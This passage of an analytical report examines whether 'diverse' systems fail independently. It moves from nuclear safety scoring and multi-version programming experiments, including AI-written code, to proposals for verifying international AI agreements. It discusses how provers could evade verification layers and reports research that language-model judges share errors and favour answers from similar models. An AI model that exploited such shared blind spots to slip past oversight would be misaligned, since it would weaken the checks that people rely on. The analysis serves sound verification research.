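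A defender could reply that an analyst should justify every credited criterion and match it to the failures being considered. The NRC report does place the scoring after a D3 assessment, which identifies where the plant is vulnerable, and presents its combinations as a complement to other design measures. A careful analyst would notice, for instance, that an analogue and a digital system that both drop the same control rods do not use different underlying mechanisms. Without the 30 points for different mechanisms, the single mark for different technologies is worth 206 points, or 0.76.

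The reply defends careful analysis well, but the total score adds little to that analysis. An analyst who has worked out which differences protect against which failures already has the answer the score was supposed to supply. If two analysts disagree about the underlying mechanism, their totals will differ by 30 points, and they cannot use the arithmetic to determine who is right.

### The mean and the missing design

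The suggested threshold of 1.0 represents the average of current practice. The NRC team's general argument is that consensus among experienced designers is a reasonable guide to effective strategies. That might justify treating the surveyed strategies as good examples, but not setting the threshold at their mean. The report gives the mean as 271 ± 64, so the scores vary considerably and some of the strategies must fall below it. If all the surveyed strategies are acceptable, a score below 1.0 cannot by itself show that a design is inadequate. The appendix describes a more modest purpose for normalisation, which is to help readers make qualitative comparisons.

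It is not even clear how many strategies went into the average. The worksheet uses 15. A nearby passage lists four from non-nuclear industries, five research and regulatory positions, and seven nuclear plants, which makes 16. Another passage excludes one of the five positions, and that would explain the difference, except that three criteria have 16 recorded uses each:

- different purpose, function, control logic or means of actuation;
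- different quantities sensed by different physical effects;
- different algorithms, logic and program architecture.

A count of 16 is impossible in a set of 15 strategies. The team may have left the excluded position in some of the counts, or included the Westinghouse system that it meant to use only for comparison. The error probably has little practical effect. If the correct total were 16 throughout, every attribute weight would fall by a sixteenth and the mean would fall too, so the normalised scores would barely change.

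The constant in the last step matters more. The NRC report's text normalises the scores by 259, whereas the equation below it and the mean on the worksheet use 271. The smaller number may be left over from an earlier draft. The difference is less than 5%, but it is enough to change the verdict on one of the report's own recommendations.

The team recommends three baseline combinations. Strategy A uses different technologies, such as analogue and digital equipment. Strategy B uses different approaches within one technology, such as a microprocessor and a programmable logic device. Strategy C uses different architectures, such as two types of microprocessor. Each baseline also includes differences under the other attributes, and the team considers all three acceptable. Applying the report's weights to the criteria in its summary table gives these totals:

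| Baseline | Total before normalisation | Divided by 271 | Divided by 259 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 380 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Strategy B | 356 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| Strategy C | 266 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

Strategy C falls just short of the pass mark of 1.0 with the constant in the equation, but passes with the constant in the text. An engineer would be right to ignore a difference this small, but here it determines whether the strategy passes.

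## Whether systems built differently fail independently

If the diversity score works, a pair of systems scoring 1.40 should fail together less often than a pair scoring 0.98. Reactor operating records can't settle this because shared failures are too rare. The 2010 NRC report cites John Bickel, who studied 141 event reports from US plants with digital protection calculators, covering more than 140 reactor-years. Only one of the 26 common-cause failures in those reports was a software failure. Most of the evidence therefore comes from probability models and from experiments in which many people, or more recently AI systems, write programs for the same task.

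The experiments with human programmers mostly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The third premise is instead that systems that differ more share fewer failures. This could be true even if no two systems were fully independent, and testing it requires comparing pairs that differ more with pairs that differ less.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee published a model that explains why separate development does not produce independent failures. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write to one specification, and pick one at random. For an input x, let θ(x) be the probability that this program fails on x. If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs meet in use gives

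P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ], the average of θ, is the probability that a single program fails, and its square is the probability that two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise, so separately written programs can at best fail independently and will usually fail together more often than that.

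Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, with θ = 0.5, and no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. Under the model, the probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times higher. This happens even though the two teams never communicate and their mistakes on any given input are independent, because if the first program has failed, the input is difficult, and the second fails with probability 0.5 instead of 0.005.

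A majority vote among three such programs is no more reliable than one program. On a difficult input, the probability that at least two of the three fail is 0.5, the same as the probability that a single program fails.

### What deliberate differences can change

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and the formula becomes

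P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, when inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Varying the overlap between the methods' difficult inputs in the example above shows how much those inputs have to differ. Each method has its own 1% of difficult inputs and again fails on them with a probability of 0.5.

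| Share of A's difficult inputs that are also difficult for B | P(both fail) | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0025 | 100 times as often |
| 50% | 0.00125 | 50 times as often |
| 10% | 0.00025 | 10 times as often |
| 1% | 0.000025 | The same |
| 0% | 0 | Never |

Forced diversity means requiring teams to use different methods instead of hoping that they will diverge by themselves. In this model, a forced difference helps only if it changes which inputs are difficult, and the formula does not include the number of differences. One change of sensor might therefore help more than ten changes to the tools and the language, which might leave the same inputs difficult.

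Forcing programs to be built differently can also make them more likely to fail together. Suppose that the same 1% of inputs are difficult for two methods, and that the careful method fails on 10% of those inputs and the careless one on 90%. Two careful programs fail together with probability 0.0001, but a careful and a careless one fail together with probability 0.0009. Preckshot described this risk when he warned against hiring an inexperienced company for the sake of diversity.

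The British nuclear industry has funded research on how to apply these ideas since 1996. The Diverse Software Project (DISPO), at City University London and Bristol University, studied "diversity-seeking decisions", such as giving two teams different tools, algorithms or test methods. According to the NRC summary, these decisions directly affect which faults the programs contain but only indirectly affect which failures they share, and no one knows how strong the indirect effect is. Despite qualitative evidence of a benefit, the researchers concluded that the best combination of attributes and criteria is "unknowable in general", and that no one can claim independence even for systems with functional diversity.

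Two of their other findings fit poorly with a points system. First, some contact between teams can improve reliability, for example when one team finds a defect in the requirements and tells the others. Second, the researchers considered different runtime platforms (including the operating system) the only form of diversity that is always necessary, because designers usually have no other defence against platform faults. Yet the score gives a different runtime environment only 15 points, half as many as different algorithms.

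### The launch interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the experiment with 27 student programs, which was designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults.

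All the programs then ran on the same million random inputs. For each input a program produced 241 yes-or-no results, and any difference from a reference program's results counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, but on some inputs eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Their later article, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three that decided by majority vote, so voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.0000015. The actual rate was roughly 25 times that.

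A defender of the diversity score could accept all of this, because the experiment shows only that a low-scoring pair of programs does not fail independently. It can't show whether a high-scoring pair does better. The students used the same language and worked from the same specification. If an analyst gave two of their programs credit for different designers, testers and algorithms, the pair would score 50 points, or 0.18 when normalised.

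### The critics and the later experiments

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the first to propose running several versions of a program side by side, rejected the result, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They thought the students who wrote the programs had followed a casual development process and that there were too few acceptance tests. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults and that experiments at UCLA had given different results.

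Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA experiment their critics cited most often, with six teams and six languages, counted faults but did not test whether failures were independent. Knight and Leveson also asked for a controlled comparison of development methods on one task, which no one had carried out.

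A larger NASA experiment, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), supported them. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs from a single specification for an aircraft's inertial measurement system, using a method close to UCLA's. After testing the programs on 921,000 inputs, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. The researchers included Kelly, one of the critics, but also Knight.

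The size of the effect is less certain. Knight and Leveson report average failure rates of 0.006 for one program and 0.0002 for three, a 30-fold improvement. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) puts the improvement at only a factor of four. By Knight and Leveson's figures, three programs failed about twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and by Bishop's, about 14 times as often. Neither account explains the difference, which may come from how the researchers averaged over groups of programs and operating modes.

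The critics were probably right that the development process matters. In a flight control experiment at the University of Iowa and Rockwell, a coordinator answered the teams' questions and sent every correction to the specification to all of them. After a first acceptance test, an average group of three programs failed about 13 times less often than one program. After a second test, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults. Bishop attributes the improvement largely to better programs with fewer common faults. Knight and Leveson had complained that this approach specifies too much of the design and so limits diversity. If they were right, the programs in this experiment may have been more alike than the students' programs and still have shared fewer failures. Because the tasks were different, this is only weak evidence against the third premise.

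The specification was the main source of common faults in the early experiments, and acceptance testing was bad at removing them. In a German experiment on reactor shutdown software, 12 of the 104 known faults came from the specification, as did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. The score has no separate criterion for using different specifications, and the experiments that used several don't settle whether it should. Bishop found that formal notation reduced specification faults, but that the value of using several specifications was less clear.

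### Different faults that cause the same failure

Two programs can also fail together when their faults have nothing in common. In the NASA experiment, two different faults affected the part of the program that identifies broken sensors. Both tended to cause failures at the moment a sensor broke, so the failures coincided.

Bishop describes a more general mechanism, error masking. Suppose that a program gives an alarm if any of several conditions is true. An error in one condition is invisible whenever another condition is true, because the alarm sounds anyway. It can show only on the inputs for which all the others are false, and these are the same inputs for every program. If that happens 10% of the time, and two programs each make an unrelated internal error 1% of the time, each visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. Independence then predicts one joint failure in a million. The actual rate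 is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or ten in a million.

The launch interceptor specification contains many such conditions, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case. Masking alone could make joint failures ten or a hundred times as frequent as they would be if failures were independent. The experiment is still valid evidence that failures can be dependent, but its numbers are a poor guide to other tasks.

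Bishop and his colleagues also found negative correlation between failures. Teams in England, Norway and Finland had written three programs for a simple reactor protection system, working from two specifications and in two languages. In a follow-up, the researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair caused failures together. Some pairs did so far more often than independence predicts, and others far less. In the strongly negative pairs, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so the two faults never caused failures together. The negative correlation in this case came from the direction in which the programs happened to fail, which none of the 25 criteria records.

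### Programs written by AI

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program and to vary one thing at a time. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the launch interceptor experiment with AI coding agents, language models connected to tools for writing and running code. It combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages into 69 configurations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs.

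At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 such inputs would be expected if they failed independently. At least two Pascal programs failed together on 419 inputs, when about 3 would be expected. Most of the failures came from two conditions that ask whether a circle of a given size can contain three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle a smaller circle is enough.

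The published counts also allow a comparison of more and less similar pairs. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, this many failed on exactly the same inputs:

| Pairs of programs | Pairs | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |
| Same agent system | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| Different agent systems | 158 | 87 (55%) |

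The pairs that differed more did slightly better in both comparisons. But the same 21 programs appear in all these pairs, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider the result encouraging, because majority votes among three programs failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. Much of that gain comes from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the average for single programs would be about 173. Voting is good at removing an outlier like this, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

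*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the third premise. The researchers had 12 language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if failures were independent, and what share of that gain the vote achieved in practice.

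| What the three voting programs had in common | Share achieved if it was the same | Share achieved if it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Some differences help much more than others. Changing the model recovered much more of the possible gain than changing the language, and changing the prompt made almost no difference, even though one prompt style included an explicit request for unconventional solutions. The gain also varied widely between pairs of models. With three programs, the best pair achieved 59% of the possible gain, but no combination was more reliable than the best single model.

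The researchers also found that programs by different models looked much less alike than programs by the same model, but still failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, most of which came from the same mistaken approach. An analyst who compared the code, or even the test results, could have mistaken these for unrelated faults.

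These problems came from programming contests, and the models did not include the largest available. The baseline also assumes that all tests are equally difficult, so part of the measured correlation comes from difficult tests, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described.

### Errors that language models share

A verifier might use language models from several developers to read documents, classify workloads or check another model's work, with the aim of avoiding shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, with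 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and unrelated people would also agree on those. The measure also doesn't capture how often both models are wrong. It matters most to a verifier who treats agreement between two models as confirmation, because that verifier won't notice a shared wrong answer.

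Kim and colleagues also estimated how much shared features and higher accuracy add to agreement on wrong answers. In the first set, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Raising the accuracy of both models by one standard deviation added about 13 points. In the second set, a shared company added 7 points, a shared base architecture 8, and higher accuracy about 5. Using models from different companies therefore helps somewhat, but it can matter less than how capable the two models are.

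*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Its measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that two models would reach just by being accurate. The researchers then had nine models judge other models' answers without access to the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate in a separate test.

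In the programming experiment, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, apparently because they avoided the simple errors that weaker models had in common. The two studies used different tasks and different measures, as one counted identical wrong answers and the other counted tests that both programs failed. It is therefore unclear whether better models will make a set of AI verifiers more or less independent, and anyone who relies on such a set would have to measure its independence on the task in question.

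### The evidence for each attribute

Most of these experiments varied the programmer, the language or both. Bishop lists nine experiments with human programmers, and the only differences he records between versions are the team, the specification and the language. None of the experiments above compared an analogue system with a digital one, or two systems that sense different quantities. The table sets the results against the seven attributes of the 2010 score, counting an AI model as a designer.

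| Attribute | What researchers varied | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle | Programmers, teams, AI models, developers | Different people do not give independence; different AI models share fewer failures than one model used repeatedly |
| Logic | Programming language, style of prompt | Language has a small effect at most; different algorithms and operating systems have no separate test |
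| Signal | Nothing | Judgement, with a good theoretical argument |
| Functional | Nothing | Judgement, with a good theoretical argument |
| Design | Nothing | Judgement |
| Equipment manufacturer | Nothing | Judgement |
| Logic processing equipment | Nothing in isolation | Judgement |

The experiments agree with the 1994 ranking on one point. Preckshot ranked programming language last among the software criteria, and Bishop found that it had little to do with how many common faults remained. This supports the criterion's rank within the software attribute, but not the weight given to either the criterion or the attribute.

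Signal and functional diversity have the strongest theoretical support. Two programs that measure different quantities receive different inputs, so there is less reason to expect the same events to be difficult for both. Bishop also recommends functional diversity as a defence against mistaken requirements. Yet the score gives functional diversity less weight than life-cycle diversity, even though the main experimental result on life-cycle diversity is that using different programmers is not enough to make programs fail independently.

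Other scoring methods have the same weakness. *Optimal Selection of Diversity Types for Safety-Critical Computer Systems* (Kharchenko, Nikitina and Vilkomir, 2014) proposes a method in which experts weight each type of diversity. In its illustrative example, programming language has the second-highest of the seven weights. The paper also cites estimates that a two-version system has from 5% to 90% as many faults as a single version, a range too wide to support precise weights.

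More experiments could improve the weights, but only for systems that fail fairly often. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together on average once in 100 million demands. If the true rate were 20 times as high, a million tests would still probably produce no joint failure.

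## What AI verification proposals claim about independent layers

Most of the layers proposed for AI verification do not exist yet, so nobody can measure how often they fail together. For now, analysts can only examine the designs and the reasons for calling them independent. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit claim of independence in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, where they write that states could eventually verify compliance with "six largely independent verification approaches". They base this on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. Their working paper covers rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months.

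### Four questions for every layer

A verifier who wants to know whether a prover is following such a rule needs answers to four questions:

1. Did the prover's chips really do the work that the prover declares?
2. Does that work comply with the rule?
3. Did the known data centres also do a large amount of undeclared work?
4. Does the prover have hidden data centres, or many chips scattered over smaller sites?

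Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar mechanisms, one for each question. A layer is broader than a single mechanism such as attestation, because a complete layer could in principle verify compliance by itself.

A prover has to evade the checks on only one question. Suppose, with invented figures, that the checks catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden data centres. A careful prover will build a hidden data centre and face a 40% chance of detection. More checks on declarations would not raise that chance, so an analyst has to count the layers separately for each question.

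| Layer | Declared work is genuine | Declared work complies | No undeclared work at known sites | No hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Signed records of each workload | Evaluations on the prover's chips | A complete set of signed records | Chips that refuse unapproved work |
| Network taps | Comparing traffic with declared work | Evaluations on separate, trusted chips | Comparing traffic with declared work | Tracking chips from factory to destruction |
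| Analog sensors | Repeating samples of declared work | Evaluations on separate, trusted chips | Comparing power use and similar readings with declared work | Servers that refuse unapproved work |
| Whistleblowers | Staff reports | Staff reports | Staff reports | Staff reports |
| Interviews | Staff answers | Staff answers | Staff answers | Staff answers |
| National intelligence | Spying | Spying | Spying | Spying |

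A layer's name may not describe every mechanism it uses. For example, the tap layer needs a quite different mechanism to find hidden chips, because nobody can attach a network tap to a building they don't know about. Baker and colleagues note that the tap and sensor layers could swap their entries in the last column. They describe only one off-chip mechanism for evaluations, so both layers would presumably use it.

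### What the six layers observe

The on-chip layer uses security features that the designer builds into the prover's own chips. One feature, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can then record and sign what the chip does. Another, Confidential Computing, would let a verifier test a model without seeing it. This layer gives the most direct view of the chips' work. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current ones could resist a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

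Network taps copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips or servers. Both sides would vet the design, and the verifier would analyse the copies on chips that it trusts. Engineers would have to redesign proprietary, very fast links to tap traffic between chips. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less. Either kind could fill a one-terabyte drive in about 0.1 to 10 seconds, so storing everything is impractical. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

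Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw and temperature. The verifier uses these readings to estimate how much computing took place and checks whether the declared work accounts for it. The estimate is difficult because a chip may use anything from under 1% to about 90% of its capacity, and power draw does not translate simply into computation. The layer therefore also includes rerunning random portions of the declared work on trusted chips. Precise results might require one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

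The other three layers rely mainly on people. A whistleblower programme gives employees a safe way to report violations. The verifier might secure a building near the prover's offices, and the prover would have to send staff there regularly, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informant. In interviews, the verifier questions staff and looks for inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies use informants, intercepted communications and cyber operations, and don't need the prover's cooperation. These methods have a long history in other fields and need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear.

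### The grounds for calling them independent

Baker and colleagues do not estimate how often two layers would miss the same violation. They come closest to defining independence when they say that each complete layer could verify compliance on its own. That describes redundancy, which two identical network taps would also provide.

Their definition of a layer gives a better argument for independence. They group mechanisms that share assumptions, so different layers should rest on different assumptions. The on-chip layer assumes that the prover's chips behave as their makers intended. Taps and sensors assume that separate devices can be trusted, and the personnel layers assume that a large group is hard to keep quiet. For example, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini.

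This argument is strongest when it compares the technical layers with the personnel layers, because they have trouble detecting different violations. If a prover could train a model on thousands of consumer devices, the technical layers would miss it, because they cover only AI chips. But the project would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it. A small, carefully vetted team might keep a secret from interviewers, but its chips would still draw power that the technical layers could detect. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this pattern makes joint failures less likely.

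Baker and colleagues also argue that the personnel layers protect the technical ones, because a state that wanted to sabotage chips would need people to find weaknesses, alter designs or tamper with equipment. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many people at the manufacturer would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design. This protection is a good reason to have both kinds of layer, but it makes them less independent. A prover who can keep insiders quiet defeats the personnel layers and can also tamper with the technical ones more easily.

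The number six therefore rests on an argument about feasibility. Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible defence against every method of evasion they identified, and they infer that each layer could provide separate evidence. They acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Their argument partly supports calling the layers "largely independent" in the sense that they work in different ways, but the statistical independence of the layers' failures is only asserted.

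### What the layers share

The next table rates how heavily each layer depends on six things. The ratings are this report's interpretation of the mechanisms that Baker and colleagues describe. "Physical access" includes access to staff, and "inspectors" includes interviewers.

| Layer | Declaration | Chip inventory | Chip maker | Physical access | Inspectors | Rule's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
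| On-chip features | Partly | Heavily | Heavily | Partly | Partly | Heavily |
| Network taps | Heavily | Heavily | Partly | Heavily | Heavily | Heavily |
| Analog sensors | Heavily | Heavily | Partly | Heavily | Heavily | Heavily |
| Whistleblowers | Partly | Little | Little | Partly | Partly | Heavily |
| Interviews | Partly | Little | Little | Partly | Heavily | Heavily |
| National intelligence | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little | Heavily |

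Every layer depends on the rule's wording. If a rule limits the computing power used for training and the prover finds a way to train a dangerous model with less, all six layers will correctly show compliance. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a separate, unsolved problem. Mistakes in the specification were also the main source of common faults in the early software experiments.

Taps and sensors have identical ratings, and they may be even less independent of each other than the table shows. Baker and colleagues concede that taps placed further from the chips might only supplement the sensor layer's repetition of declared work rather than provide an independent guarantee. Both layers need trusted computers to analyse confidential data. If the verifier uses the same computers for both, one fault or act of sabotage could corrupt both results. The on-chip layer could send its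 records to those computers too.

The sensor layer also combines two mechanisms that depend on each other, so a failure of either weakens the other. Sensors can estimate the total amount of computing, but the verifier has to repeat samples of the declared work to know how much of that total is genuine. This test is more reliable if the sensors show that the prover had little spare computing power to fabricate records.

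The on-chip layer depends on the inventory because older chips and chips from undiscovered factories may lack the required features. The verifier would have to find them first, probably with satellite images and informants. Baker and colleagues accept that chips that block unapproved work are therefore only partly redundant with the other ways of finding hidden data centres.

Some layers can also interfere with each other. Confidential Computing may encrypt the traffic that network taps are supposed to analyse. The prover could disclose the keys under controlled conditions, or leave the feature off during normal operation and test it on a small share of the chips. Either way, the two layers would have to be designed together. Stronger computer security could also make it harder for intelligence agencies to break in and look for violations.

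Whistleblowing and interviews would probably share many facilities and procedures. Staff would visit the same building for both, and the verifier could invite reports during the interviews. The prover would supply the list of relevant staff, although the verifier could check it against publications and other public sources. All three personnel layers also weaken if the prover uses fewer people, and Baker and colleagues expect that AI may automate much of the engineering work.

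Baker and colleagues treat inspections for hidden data centres, and cameras in known ones, as supplementary mechanisms rather than layers. But the technical layers need inspections, cameras or similar measures to detect tampering, so a corrupt or badly trained inspectorate could weaken three of the six layers.

The number of useful layers also depends on the violation. If the prover deploys a powerful model on a small scale, few people need to know about it, and the computing may fall within the sensors' margin of error. Baker and colleagues think only on-chip features and network taps might detect this. These two layers can conflict over encryption.

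Suppose, again with invented figures, that each layer misses half of all violations. If all six layers fail independently, 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, of violations escape detection. If taps and sensors always miss the same violations as each other, and so do whistleblowing and interviews, there are only four independent chances of detection, and 0.5⁴, or about 6.3%, escape. If only two layers can detect a small deployment, 25% of small deployments escape even if those two layers fail independently.

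### Combination and substitution in other proposals

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, make the more modest claim that all verification tools are imperfect and that states will often have to combine them so that one makes up for another's weaknesses. This does not require the tools to fail independently, but the benefit depends on whether the designers have identified the weaknesses correctly.

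The proposals assume that verification will be difficult because developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, better algorithms will quickly make each chip more useful, and armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that treaties may have to cover. These assumptions make the proposals' conclusions about feasibility more robust but do not address whether two tools would fail together.

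One scheme described as workable combines special-purpose verification hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can run confidential computations. Because the scheme requires both parts, they look more like two stages of one layer than two layers. If every site sends evidence to the same verified data centre, a fault there could affect the results for all of them.

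Harack and colleagues also disagree in part with the list of six. They think methods that don't need a rival state's cooperation, such as satellite images and espionage, are of limited use for learning what computations the rival is running. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as a full layer that addresses all four questions, although they too are unsure how well it would work. If Harack and colleagues are right, intelligence could still help find large data centres but would add little evidence about what happens inside them.

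Scher and Thiergart (2024) find in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace them. Such substitution makes an early agreement more practical without making its layers more independent. An inspection that replaces a missing technical check leaves the number of checks unchanged. If the same inspectors replace missing checks in several layers, those layers also gain a common point of failure.

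### Diverse computers inside one layer

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies diversity to the processors within a single system. This 2026 working draft assumes that two rival states have the best cyber capabilities in the world and that neither trusts the other's chips. The system would work as follows:

1. Network taps at the edge of a group of AI servers compute hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of the traffic and send only these to the verifier.
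2. The prover keeps the traffic itself and recomputes the hashes, to make sure that the taps have not sent anything else.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the prover must feed the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
4. Three small clusters, of which the prover, the verifier and a third party each trust one, repeat the AI computation and check it against the rule.
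5. The clusters release a result only if they all agree, and any disagreement leads to an investigation.

Of the four proposals, Cankaya's comes closest to the nuclear idea of diversity. Cankaya states that the cross-checks are secure only if the clusters do not have the same vulnerabilities. The clusters' components must therefore come from different supply chains, and the clusters should not share too much code or have very similar architectures. The rule for releasing results is also stricter than the majority votes in the software experiments, because a violation gets through this step only if all three clusters make the same mistake.

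They could still do so if they ran the same screening program. Some rules also require judgement, for example about whether someone has used a model for fraud, and Cankaya suggests language models could act as inspectors. Choosing different models for the three clusters would be of limited help, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Random sampling has a similar limit. If a fraction p of the records contains violations and the verifier checks n of them, the probability of finding at least one violation is

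P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records contain violations, 300 checks give a 95% chance of detecting at least one. But the formula assumes that checking a record always reveals any violation in it. If all three clusters miss a certain kind of violation, increasing the number of checks from 300 to 3,000 won't help detect it.

The architecture also gets most of its evidence from a single source, the tapped links. It assumes that the prover can communicate with the monitored servers only through these links, so guards, sensors and inspections have to prevent any other connection. The prover lists what each stretch of traffic contains, and the clusters check this list against the traffic, so the system does not rely on the prover's honesty about the contents.

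Cankaya proposes an optional test of the servers' memory as "a second, independent evidence capture mechanism". The verifier asks a server for an unpredictable piece of the data it is supposed to hold and measures how long the answer takes. A slow answer may mean the data is stored elsewhere. The test provides a different kind of evidence because it examines what a machine stores instead of what it sends. However, Cankaya also suggests that a modified network tap could carry out the test. The two mechanisms would then share a device, and its failure could disable both.

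### Prototypes, pilots and operators

The existing tests cover individual components. Researchers at Rice University built a switch that removes hidden signals from network traffic, but it was reprogrammable. Cankaya wants a version with fixed logic, which nobody has made yet. The engineering firm Amodo Design has run early experiments on wiping memory and is studying whether simple optical splitters work at the speeds of AI networks. Cankaya's proof-of-concept program has reproduced the exact rounding errors of a small language model, which matters because the three clusters must obtain identical results.

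SAFER PATH, a design for computing securely on untrusted processors, calls for physically different processors, but its builders demonstrated it with a prototype of 30 identical cores on a single chip. The prototype showed that the arrangement could work, not that different processors would avoid sharing the same faults. Cankaya does not consider the full AI architecture ready for laboratory attack tests.

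Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety evaluations. The pilot tested part of the on-chip layer with a willing participant, which is easier than checking a state that wants to cheat.

It is also unclear how many organisations would run the layers. Baker and colleagues leave open whether the verifier should be a rival state or a third party. In a bilateral agreement, one government could run both its own intelligence service and all the layers that need the prover's cooperation. An international agency might win the prover's trust more easily, but it would take longer to set up and lack a major state's intelligence capabilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations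 from national agencies. A compromise would be a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries as interviewers.

Timing also affects the number of layers. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that provers could evade the technical layers until research and infrastructure have advanced considerably, but think the personnel layers could offer some assurance with little preparation. An agreement that took effect before the technology was ready would therefore have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which are all weaker against a small and loyal team.

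## What each attribute would mean for AI verification

To score two AI verification layers, an analyst first needs a definition of each nuclear attribute that fits AI systems. No published work appears to apply the attributes to AI verification, so the definitions below are this report's own.

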